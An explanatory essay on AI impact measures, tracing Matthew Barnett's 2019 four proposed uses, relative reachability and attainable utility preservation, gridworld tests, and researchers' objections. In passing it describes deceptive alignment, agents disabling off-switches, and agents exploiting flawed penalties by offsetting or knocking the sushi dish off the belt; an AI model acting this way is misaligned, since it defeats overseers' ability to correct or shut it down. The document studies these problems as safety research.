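# Matthew Barnett's four ways an impact measure could help alignment

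## How researchers tried to measure impact, 2012 to 2019

An impact measure is a function that scores how large the effects of an AI's action or policy are, so that a designer can penalize large effects. In August 2019, Matthew Barnett published a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment*. He separated four uses for such a measure, hoping to show why some researchers were optimistic about the idea and others were not. Barnett assumed his readers knew the measures of the time and the problems with earlier ones, and the four uses make little sense without that background.

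### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual example of the problem. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot is trained to maximize its total reward over time, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. If the reward depends only on the box, the best route may go straight through the vase, because a robot that maximizes this reward will do a great deal of damage to the rest of the room for a tiny gain in speed. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not call for.

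Impact measures are an attempt to prevent all unwanted side effects at once. The designer multiplies the measure by a penalty weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind described the aim as "minimalistic value alignment". It is hard to specify exactly what humans want, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier.

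A badly written reward is only one way for an AI to end up with the wrong goal. In value learning, the AI infers what people want from evidence about them, and it can infer wrongly. Training can also produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) warns that the safety properties of the training process may not transfer to such a model. Designers would therefore like an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. An impact penalty would limit the damage from a wrong goal until the operators step in, whatever the source of the mistake.

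### Holding the world steady

Researchers wrote little about impact measures in the first years. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) recalled that a survey of the early literature that tried to be fairly complete had found four works. The oldest was a request for help from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (2012), Armstrong imagined a master AI whose only act is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple, which then makes paperclips. The code travels along a wire, and with a small probability a random event erases it. The baseline, the situation with which one compares an action's effects, is the world in which the code is erased and there is no disciple. The disciple has low impact if the future looks much the same whether or not the code got through.

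Comparing the two futures world by world fails because any exact world either contains a working disciple or does not, so its probability is near zero in one of the two futures. Armstrong instead proposed grouping similar worlds by a huge list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, the pesticide used on strawberries, and the number of lolcats viewed each minute. The penalty is the sum of |P(W | code arrives) − P(W | code erased)| over all groups W. Armstrong conceded that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos without changing GDP or lolcat views. He hoped that enough varied measurements would make this too risky for an AI whose utility stops growing at a thousand paperclips.

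Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed this idea into a framework. Their AI maximizes U = u − μR, where u is the utility of its task, R is the penalty and μ has the same role as λ. Because the task utility is bounded and the penalty is unbounded, success at the task cannot offset unlimited impact. One candidate for R takes a list of world variables and compares the probability of each combination of their values if the AI is turned on with its probability if the AI is never turned on. The penalty is the largest difference. The list should contain millions or even billions of variables and be as varied as possible, with examples including air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Another candidate replaces the physical variables with a large set of utility functions and checks that learning whether the AI was turned on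 makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. This second candidate was the more fruitful idea, since attainable utility preservation, one of the two leading measures of 2019, is close to it.

Choosing μ was also difficult. The obvious method is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out that a million reductions might produce no action and the next might skip the safe range entirely. There might even be no safe range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could alter economic policy or the development of AI.

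Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought the whole approach mistaken. In a comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a huge penalty over the state of the world would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken. Such an AI, Yudkowsky wrote, "will exert lots and lots of power". Yudkowsky's later article *Low impact*, on the explanatory site Arbital, describes the failures using the example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and penalized for the distance between the resulting world and the world in which it did nothing.

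- Fewer people die after the cure, and that is a deviation, so the AI offsets it by keeping the annual death statistics where they were.
- Whatever the AI does will eventually rearrange the weather. The atmosphere's share of the penalty is then at its maximum already, and steering a hurricane on purpose costs nothing extra.
- People react to what the AI does. To hold the world to its expected course, the AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spreads across galaxies to keep everything else in place.

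Armstrong and Levinstein partly addressed the problem of chaos by counting only the differences one could predict beforehand. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a very close election, the impact still counts as low, because any small event could have swung it. Yudkowsky was uneasy with this kind of patch, asking whether it is acceptable to release poison into the environment so long as one does not know whom it will hurt.

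Offsetting is no easier to fix. One option is to exempt all the consequences of completing the task from the penalty. If the task is to paint every car pink, this exempts owners noticing their pink cars, but it also exempts self-replicating pink nanomachines in the paint. Telling these apart seems to require a judgment about which consequences are good. In 2019, critics argued that no useful impact measure can be value-agnostic, that is, defined without any information about what humans care about.

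### From changed facts to lost possibilities

These problems all arise because the early measures were based on how different the world is. By that standard, every displaced air molecule counts, and so does every life saved. A broken vase is bad because nobody can have it intact afterwards, whereas a gust of wind moves far more matter but leaves people able to do almost everything they could do before. A measure based on what an agent can still do would exclude most of the chaotic changes but include the broken vase. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* describes the two notions as a "difference in world models" and "differences in what we are able to do".

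Amodei and colleagues had already looked at one quantity of the newer sort, empowerment, which measures in bits how precisely an agent's actions control its future state. It works poorly as a penalty. A button that can cut the power to a million houses gives its owner only one bit of empowerment, and an agent penalized for empowerment may smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found a better quantity. They work in a Markov decision process, a model made up of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. The reachability of state y from state x is

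Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the expected value and γ is a discount factor, at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The state the agent is in has reachability 1, and a state it can never get to has 0.

The simplest penalty on this basis is 1 − Reach(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ the baseline state. It grows as the agent cuts itself off from the baseline, but any irreversible act sends it to its maximum, so that after one broken vase the next hundred are free. Relative reachability goes through every state x in the environment, takes the amount by which x has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages:

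d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the "max" means that only losses of reachability count toward the penalty. Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty keeps rising.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, supply the agent with auxiliary rewards, other goals that it does not pursue but whose attainability it keeps track of. They do this with Q-values. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect, under auxiliary reward i, if it takes action a in state s and from then on acts as well as possible for that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

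Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Q-values have no natural unit, so the formula needs a yardstick. With positive auxiliary rewards this can be Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Another choice, which Barnett quotes from one of Turner's posts, is the penalty for some mild reference action such as making one paperclip. The agent then maximizes

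R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task. Turner and colleagues read λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be. Relative reachability fits the same mold: take one auxiliary reward per state, paying 1 for being there, and count only the losses.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include what people care about. AUP relies on the assumption that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in their experiments, which suggests that abilities are correlated, at least in very small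 worlds. But AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, and these are only a proxy for ours.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. An agent can cross the room by breaking the vase or by going around it, and each route counts as a single action. One auxiliary reward depends on the vase. The other depends on something across the room, which the agent reaches sooner by breaking the vase.

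| | Task reward | Q₁ | Q₂ | Penalty | Penalty/Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11/15 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5/15 |

Without a penalty, the agent breaks the vase because the reward is 1 for breaking it and 0.9 for going round. With a penalty, it goes round only if 0.9 − λ(0.5/15) exceeds 1 − λ(11/15), which rearranges to λ(10.5/15) > 0.1, or λ > 1/7. At λ = 27, the penalty for going round cancels the 0.9 reward, and the agent may as well stand still. The useful range, from 1/7 to 27, is wide only because of the numbers in this example. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, the upper limit was 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and brought every auxiliary Q-value to zero, which made the penalty equal to Scale and the net reward for finishing 1 − λ. Setting λ was still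 a research problem in 2026, when *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposed adjusting it while the agent runs.

The rise in Q₂ from 5 to 6 adds to the penalty for breaking the vase, even though an agent becoming more capable of good things may seem harmless. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the penalty covers disabling the off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch raises the agent's Q-values, and a penalty on losses alone would not include that increase. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

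### Baselines and the gridworld tests

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor one can bring back the failures Yudkowsky described. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, which are tiny environments laid out like a chessboard, where the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues had assembled a set of gridworlds as minimal safety checks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each gives the agent a reward and has a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well and how safely it did the job.

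In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry human. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, the human eating the sushi counted as a loss the agent could prevent, and agents with either relative reachability or the AUP measure knocked the dish off. This is an example of the stasis problem. Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline avoids the problem, because the human eats the sushi in that case too.

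On another belt, a vase is moving toward its destruction, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a measure with that inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every step the vase stays intact. In most variants, the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP already uses through ∅, fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, taking everything earlier as given. The agent is penalized for each action only once and has nothing left to offset, and every variant with this baseline passed.

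In the third test, the agent could push a box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. The simple unreachability penalty failed with every baseline, because either push makes the exact starting position unreachable and incurs the full penalty. Relative reachability and the AUP measure passed with every baseline. Across the three environments, the best performers were these two measures with the stepwise baseline and an undiscounted form of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

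The stepwise baseline can miss damage. If an agent sets a vase down on a moving belt, the vase doesn't break until some steps later, so the measure has to compare the later results of acting and of doing nothing. And in a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so spilling coffee isn't penalized by comparison.

Turner and colleagues tested their agents in five gridworlds, four from earlier work and one of their own with an off-switch. AUP with a model of its environment passed all five. Relative reachability, using the inaction baseline and counting only losses, failed in the off-switch gridworld and in one with a conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass those too if it used their baseline and absolute differences, which suggests that AUP's success came more from those choices than from measuring effects on goals instead of states.

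For these tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each penalty in each environment and picked the one that performed best. A designer in the real world has no hidden score to tune against. The exact form of relative reachability also compares all pairs of states, which is infeasible in environments much bigger than a gridworld. Barnett was unsure that the gridworld results were particularly significant, and gave "the force of intuitive arguments for each approach" as the main reason for studying impact measures.

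## The objections of spring and summer 2019

The doubts Barnett wanted to sort out had been public for months. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants for work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, including $30,000 for Alex Turner, the PhD student behind AUP. Oliver Habryka of the fund recommended the grant but added an unusual disclaimer. Habryka admired the way Turner worked, but thought research on impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and said that other researchers agreed. Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from people who were excited about the work.

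Turner then posted a question on LessWrong asking where this pessimism came from. A pessimist could think either that measuring impact is intractable or that even a full solution would be of little use. Turner's own list, written after five minutes' thought, was mostly about usefulness, while most respondents doubted that a good measure could exist at all.

### Whether a good measure can exist

Rohin Shah, who edited the weekly Alignment Newsletter, had argued in March that it is hard to design an impact measure that does not depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe, and still leaves the AI able to do useful work. Researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on human values because an impact penalty is most valuable when value learning has gone wrong, and a penalty based on value learning would then go wrong too.

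Shah had shown in an earlier exchange with Turner how easy it is to get safety by giving up usefulness. In his example, the task reward is never more than 1, doing nothing earns 0, and every other action carries a penalty of 2. Any other action therefore nets at most −1, so the agent always does nothing. This penalty requires no knowledge of human values and meets nearly all the criteria Turner had proposed for a good measure. Without it, the agent is useful and possibly dangerous.

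Shah also used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been just as small. A measure with no information about values has to give AlphaGo the same score in both cases, so it will either forbid the harmless AlphaGo or permit the catastrophic one.

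Turner answered that people who lose to a program can still switch it off and go back to winning. He argued that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, and that a single defeat does not ruin human goals forever. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, offered an apparent exception, the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people hold this goal so absolutely.

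Shah's argument is therefore a conjecture. It fails if what people regard as catastrophes nearly always involves a loss of options, because a measure could then detect catastrophes without information about why people mind them. But that would be a fact about human values, so a designer who relied on it would already be using a little information about those values.

Daniel Filan, who later hosted AXRP, argued that a computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People then do things at slightly different times, meet different people and have different children. *Low impact* contains an earlier version of this worry. An AI may learn that all of its possible actions influence every quark in its future light cone, the region its effects can ever reach. A penalty that counts how many things an action influences would then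 be the same for every action and no longer affect which one the AI picks. The AI could be safe in training and become unsafe when its understanding of physics improves.

Filan concluded that an impact measure would have to represent the world in much the way humans do when they judge which outcomes are better. Working out that representation might take as much human input as value learning, and anyone who had it could do value learning directly instead. Filan described this as more of an impression than a belief. Dai had a similar intuition that impact measures might work in toy models, but that what counts as a negative side effect in the real world is too complex to capture.

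Turner thought this objection did not apply to AUP, because AUP compares what an agent can do, not how the world is arranged. Suppose someone could rotate a distant shell of the universe, forever out of reach, by 180 degrees. Relative reachability gives this the highest possible impact score, because none of the states that were reachable before can be reached now. Ruining the Earth while sparing what one person needs to survive would score no higher. Yet the rotation hardly affects what that person can still achieve, and ruining the Earth reduces it more.

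After talking with Turner, Shah pointed out that the theory of impact as a change in how well someone can get what they really want is separate from AUP itself, which has to use auxiliary rewards because nobody can write down what people really want. The shell example supports the theory, but it supports AUP only if the auxiliary rewards also ignore the shell, which depends on how the designer chooses them. Filan made much the same point in the thread, arguing that choosing auxiliary rewards is in effect choosing a representation, and that a bad choice will either rule out all realistic action or let harm through. Turner asked for a central example of such a failure, and Filan did not have one.

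Victoria Krakovna's answer carries particular weight because it came from a designer of relative reachability. Krakovna listed three concerns, starting with the most serious.

- Irrelevant factors. Most randomly chosen auxiliary rewards would depend on things like the positions of air molecules, so the penalty would mostly track those. An agent that cannot perceive air molecules avoids the problem, but it may also fail to perceive poisonous gas in a room.
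- Butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change who is born. People deal with this by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. An AI with the same exemption could cause butterfly effects on purpose and channel its impact through them. Limiting the AI's ability to predict would help, at a cost in usefulness.
- A chaotic world. Every action is irreversible, and so is inaction, since each leads to a future made up of different exact states. Krakovna expected this to matter least. If one auxiliary reward pays for the presence of vases, breaking a vase lowers it in every one of those futures, however the molecules lie.

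If these concerns are right, a penalty cannot distinguish what people would call low impact from high impact. It will then punish harmless actions along with harmful ones, and the designer will have to give up some usefulness to get safety, as Shah predicted. But Krakovna thought a measure only had to be easier to specify than human values as a whole, and did not have to be value-agnostic. RLSP, a method for learning preferences, was already a candidate. It looks at the state of an environment in which people have been acting and infers what they must care about. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. RLSP needs no further human input, and Krakovna considered its output in effect an impact measure.

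### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong sharpened the dispute on 26 August, less than three weeks after Barnett's posts began. In *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot has to cross a shallow pool that has a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

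Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If they want the same balance of salts, restoring it is hard, and if they want the same molecules, it is impossible. The bucket might hold ordinary water, water prepared for an industrial process, or the last bath of someone's late husband. Reversibility means getting back to a similar enough state, and only human preferences determine what is similar enough.

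Turner replied that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket. Armstrong answered that this cannot be a general rule. Every action does irreparable harm according to some conceivable set of values, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never move. It has to be willing to kick the bucket when people don't mind and the shortcut is worth taking.

Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might partly solve the problem without human preferences. If a salt mixture is expensive to recreate, spilling it lowers the agent's ability to pursue every goal for which the mixture is useful, roughly by the cost of replacing it. The penalty would be larger for spilling the industrial water than for spilling ordinary water. This seems right, but it doesn't help the widow, whose bathwater can't be replaced and has no practical use to anyone else.

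Krakovna proposed two ways to add the missing information. A designer could lower the penalty weight when the task is urgent, for instance when the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool. The designer could also weight some states or auxiliary rewards more than others, inferring the weights from the starting state. Armstrong was content with this, since he thought some knowledge of human preferences is necessary, but not all of it, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

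That last remark also answers Turner's argument that a reliable measure based on human values would be as hard to build as an aligned AI, since one could turn the measure around and have an AI maximize whatever is good by that measure. Turning it around works only if the measure separates good changes from bad ones. A penalty needs only the size of a change, and people can agree that a new dam is a large change even if they disagree about whether it is good.

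In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible, and credited Shah with the point. Krakovna was not sure how good an example the bucket was but accepted the conclusion. Krakovna was uncertain about Filan's other worry, that a measure containing human preferences may be no easier to build than value learning, but suggested that people might find a reward function easier to interpret if one part of it is explicitly about low impact. This benefit is more modest than the original hope of a simple rule that would spare designers the question of what humans want.

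### Whether a good measure would help

Vaniver, another LessWrong contributor, doubted that impact was a separate problem. Splitting a hard problem in two only helps if one can solve each part without the other. Vaniver expected a solution to alignment to include something like an impact measure, much as a polite person tries not to startle birds, but did not see how working on the measure first would bring that solution closer.

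Turner asked why a correct measure of impact would not be enough, even with a faulty goal. Vaniver answered that a goal can overvalue some option so badly that the AI accepts a large, correctly measured impact to get it. If the faulty reward for a plan is 1,000 and its weighted penalty is 100, the AI goes ahead. A limit on the task reward, which Armstrong and Levinstein's framework already included, prevents this. Vaniver's objection is therefore strongest against designs with no such limit. However, someone still has to choose the limit and the weight, and both choices depend on how valuable the task is.

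The need to choose a weight also bothered Abram Demski, a researcher in the foundations of AI alignment. He compared an impact penalty to a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, and thought it was bad to have to persuade people to keep it near the safe end. In a grimmer version on Turner's own list, many groups can build powerful AI but none can align it, and the first group to set the slider too far toward capability or abandon the measure causes a catastrophe for everyone.

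Demski preferred mild optimization, in which an AI does not search as hard as it can for the best-scoring plan. An AI with an impact penalty still searches with full force, so if the measure is slightly wrong, it will look for plans that exploit the error. The penalty could then make the AI worse than if it had none. This happened on a small scale when agents knocked a sushi dish off the belt because of a bad baseline. Demski granted that a mildly optimizing AI may cause a catastrophe through negligence because it isn't trying very hard, while a low-impact AI would work to avoid one.

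Turner's question quoted Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who had a different picture of how things go wrong. Christiano expected AI to make the world more complex and faster to change, until people have little idea what is happening and must rely on AI to get anywhere. They would keep going because they believe nobody else will give them time to stop. They would also want AI to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and help build better AI, all of which are meant to change the world a great deal. Christiano asked, "In what sense do the terrible situations involve higher objective impact" than the behavior people intended? For example, a government that hands one more decision to an AI each month may never take a step that stands out from the rest.

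Christiano did see a place for impact measures if people could build an AI that would transform the world, agreed not to, and worried about doing it by accident. He thought this situation unlikely and without precedent.

Turner replied that a measure could limit how much each AI changes the world, and that with a good measure the combined effect of many AIs would not exceed the sum of their separate limits. This would slow things down, but the sum grows with the number of AIs, so a million small changes in the same direction may still add up to a large one. Turner also hoped that low-impact AIs could serve as technical advisers who help researchers solve the rest of alignment, while admitting that acting on their advice would not be low impact in any simple sense. These replies do not answer Christiano's objection. The disaster Christiano described does not require any AI to seize power,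 so the objection leaves open whether a penalty could stop a single AI from doing so.

### Different jobs for one measure

Much of the disagreement was about what the measure was for. Christiano judged it as a safeguard for AIs that help run a fast-changing world. Vaniver wanted a step toward a full solution of alignment. Armstrong's robot has to tell one bucket from another, whereas Turner was trying to prevent catastrophes and did not much mind if a robot took a longer route. Dai drew a similar distinction in the April thread. An AI that is safe only because it avoids catastrophic side effects may still cause lesser ones, so people should use it only for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where the lesser harms are justified, and not to invent a better widget or advance someone's career. Dai added that researchers often don't say which of these standards they are aiming for.

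Turner came to a similar view that August. In a comment on Barnett's account of recent measures, Turner stopped using the old list of criteria as a guide, though Shah's three still seemed about right. In debates over such criteria, Turner wrote, "each of us probably secretly had a different goal in mind". Turner's own goal was to let designers keep correcting an AI until it does the right thing. In the meantime, the AI must not make what people want unattainable or much harder to get, or gain so much power that the designers can no longer correct it.

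In *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment*, Barnett suspected that some critics faulted impact measures for failing to do something they were never meant to do. This defense requires saying what the measures were meant to do, and Barnett gave four answers.

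## The four uses Barnett proposed in August 2019, and the first replies

Barnett published his four uses for an impact measure on 8 August 2019, in the third of a series of daily posts. He had surveyed the early measures in the first post. In the second, he explained relative reachability and AUP and listed the critics' complaints, but left his own view for the third. There he did not endorse impact measures as an especially tractable or important research area, but he thought it useful to gather some of the strongest arguments for them.

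### A penalty that fades as the AI learns

The first use takes its name from machine learning, where a regularizer is a term added to the training objective to keep a model from fitting noise in limited data. One common regularizer is the L2 penalty, a constant times the sum of the squares of the model's parameters. In ridge regression, which fits a line to data with an L2 penalty, the penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that each parameter comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero. This assumption makes large values unlikely unless the data support them.

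The simplest case is a model that estimates one number, w, from n noisy measurements with average m. If it minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty of 10w², the best estimate is

w = m · n / (n + 10)

After one measurement the estimate is an eleventh of the average, after ten it is half, and after 990 it is 99 percent. The penalty matters less with each measurement because each one adds another squared error to the total while the weight on w² stays at 10.

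Barnett applied this reasoning to ambitious value learning, in which an AI tries to work out what humans ultimately value and then optimizes the world for it. Because such an AI starts with a poor guess, Barnett wanted it to be extra cautious about acting on the guess until it had a great deal of evidence. He suggested an impact penalty that shrinks as the evidence comes in, and had not seen anyone else describe impact measures this way. In his toy scenario, the AI begins by studying people and helping in small ways, such as doing the laundry and the dishes. Once it fully understands human culture and philosophy, it takes actions with much more impact, like becoming the CEO of a corporation.

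Unlike the penalty in ridge regression, an impact penalty does not fade by itself, because the reward for crossing a room is no larger after a thousand observations of people than after one. The designer has to write a rule that lowers λ, and Barnett did not propose one.

The vase example gives an idea of what the rule must do. With the numbers used earlier, the agent goes round the vase only if λ is above 1/7. Suppose λ starts at 1 and halves with each batch of evidence about human values. After two batches it is 1/4, and the agent still goes round. After three it is 1/8, and the agent breaks the vase unless it has learned in the meantime that people mind. Let v be the amount that the agent's learned reward subtracts for a broken vase. Breaking it then earns 1 − v instead of 1, and the agent goes round if

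v + 0.7λ > 0.1

An AI that has learned nothing about vases has v = 0 and needs λ above 1/7, as before. At v = 0.05 it needs λ above 1/14, and once v exceeds 0.1 it needs no penalty. Fading the penalty is therefore safe only if the AI has learned by then whether the vase matters. Three batches of evidence about laundry would lower λ as far as three batches about vases, but they would leave v at 0. If people don't care about the vase, v = 0 is correct, and the AI merely loses a tenth of a point per trip until the penalty fades.

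*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) offers a way to generalize this by separating the reward for the task from a reward for leaving alone whatever people want left alone. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves already, so a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the second reward. The penalty stands in for everything the AI has not yet learned, and v replaces it for only one vase. A designer who fades the whole penalty at once assumes that the AI has learned about everything else too.

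It is also risky to let the AI's own confidence determine how quickly the penalty is lowered. An AI that thinks there is a 20 percent chance the vase is worth a full point to someone expects to lose 0.2 points by breaking it, so it goes around the vase even when λ is zero. The penalty is needed most when the AI is confident and wrong, and such an AI will also wrongly think it has enough evidence.

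Barnett did not expect the future to look like his scenario. He was not too optimistic about ambitious value learning, but he thought narrower kinds of value learning could still benefit from a penalty. Asya Bergal, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter that September, was most excited about this use and the next one.

### A penalty during training

Barnett usually pictured advanced AI as current methods scaled up dramatically, and he worried most that training might produce a misaligned mesa-optimizer. Developers could try to make any mesa-optimizer adopt the training goal, but Barnett was pessimistic about this without radical new insights, and thought it would require solving a huge part of alignment. The alternative was to restrict the search over models so that it could only find certain safe optimizers.

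Barnett imagined building an explicit optimizer into the core of every candidate model. Training would adjust a limited set of parameters, few enough for people to see what utility function the core was optimizing but not so few that the search became useless. The designer could then add an impact penalty directly to that utility function. He admitted he found it hard to imagine exactly how this would work.

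The penalty would apply only while developers train and test the model. A model starts out unaligned and improves gradually, so developers would not want it to try anything drastic at any point in training. Barnett granted that it is hard at first to see how an AI could do harm before deployment, but he expected larger experiments to need agents that understand more about the real world while they train. He also pointed to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. He meant the penalty as a short-term patch, not for the AIs that people would eventually deploy.

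This proposal depends mostly on the model's core being readable. If developers only subtract the penalty from the training reward, training will favor models that behave as if they cared about impact, but a mesa-optimizer's own goal may not include the penalty. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger also distinguished between adding a measure to the training loss and verifying, from a model's inner workings, that it behaves according to the measure. He thought verification could help with mesa-optimizers.

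Here λ changes in a single step. It might be 1 throughout training and 0 from the day of deployment. With the vase numbers, the agent goes around the vase in every test and breaks it as soon as it is deployed. The penalty prevents damage during testing, but good behavior at λ = 1 is poor evidence of what the agent will do at λ = 0. Developers could find out by reading the model's goal, if Barnett's core is readable. They could also lower λ in stages during testing and watch for a change in behavior, but a deceptive model would show no change until after deployment.

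### A penalty that stays on

The third use is for AIs that people never intend to use on large problems. Barnett's examples were oracles, which only answer questions, and task AIs, which carry out a limited job. As he understood it, one of the main problems with oracles was distinguishing "just giving us true important information" from heavily optimizing the world in the process. He thought an impact measure could make that distinction.

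However, an oracle that correctly answers a question such as how to cure a disease changes the world enormously. A penalty that counts what people do with the answer will keep the oracle from answering the most important questions. If the penalty leaves those effects out, the oracle can choose its words to steer its readers. Exempting the consequences of painting cars pink had the same problem, and Barnett did not say how a measure would avoid it.

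The argument for a task AI is that it could perform some important action that gives humanity time to solve the harder parts of alignment. Barnett was less optimistic about this plan, which he thought would require very advanced coordination. He expected the most competitive AIs to be models specialized for particular services. Even a low-impact general AI that did its job might be outcompeted by AIs with no impact penalty. Still, he thought people are more likely to align an AI if they have a good theory of what is going on inside it, and that building AIs as explicit agents might provide one. If humanity built AIs that way, impact measures could be immensely valuable.

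In the newsletter, Bergal and Shah both worried about competitiveness. If λ stays fixed at 1 until the AI is retired, the agent in the vase example never breaks a vase and earns 0.9 on every trip. A rival with λ = 0 earns 1, and a buyer who looks only at completed tasks will choose the rival. If the buyer owns the vase, the cautious agent may well be the better purchase. But the rival keeps its advantage when the damage falls on other people or appears years later, as it does in most of the catastrophes that impact measures are supposed to prevent.

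Bergal raised the objection only against the influence-limiter use, but it also weakens the two uses Bergal preferred. An AI that spends its first years doing laundry may be competing with AIs that already run corporations. Turner's reasons for pessimism included the pressure to cut corners on any safety measure that adds overhead, such as the extra training time needed when developers start cautiously and loosen the limits slowly. A temporary penalty is a smaller disadvantage than a permanent one, but a developer in a race may still refuse to accept it.

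Barnett thought most people had the influence-limiter use in mind when they argued about impact measures. It seemed to him to explain why they demanded that a measure be useful as well as safe and value-neutral, a combination Shah doubted anyone could achieve. Barnett knew of at least one person looking for ways to make the existing penalties useful in this role, but he had no good model of how to do it and offered no rebuttal to Shah's doubt.

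### Studying impact to clear up confusion

Barnett's fourth use is deconfusion, research that aims to replace vague ideas with precise ones so that people can think about a subject without misunderstanding each other. This use does not require anyone to deploy a penalty. Impact is close to other alignment ideas, including corrigibility, mild optimization, safe shutdown and task AIs. Barnett suspected that distinguishing them clearly would help researchers describe a new technique as, say, a combination of two known ones without the drawbacks of a third.

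Barnett modeled his list on *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant made progress by sorting the ways this can happen, without needing a solution. For example, a school judged by test scores may drop every untested subject, or its teachers may alter the answers, and these two ways of spoiling the scores need different remedies.

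Barnett's idea of impact drew on a distinction he had illustrated two days earlier, between changes in the world and changes in what people can do. Becoming president is a big event in someone's life more because of the power that comes with the office, such as control of the military, than because of any particular change in the world. Barnett also applied the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers events that could "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. On one reading, potential means what people are able to do.

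In the comments under Barnett's post of 7 August, a reader called Gurkenglas misunderstood AUP as keeping as many utility functions as possible within reach, in the hope that humanity's was among them. Turner replied that an AI's ability to do the right thing is different from people's ability to make it do so. For example, a thief could easily return your television, but you may have no way to make the thief do it. Turner described AUP as a design for an agent that achieves its goal without gaining or losing power, and said it had been a mistake to introduce the measure with all utility functions. On this account, one could even penalize a paperclip maker for becoming more or less able to make paperclips.

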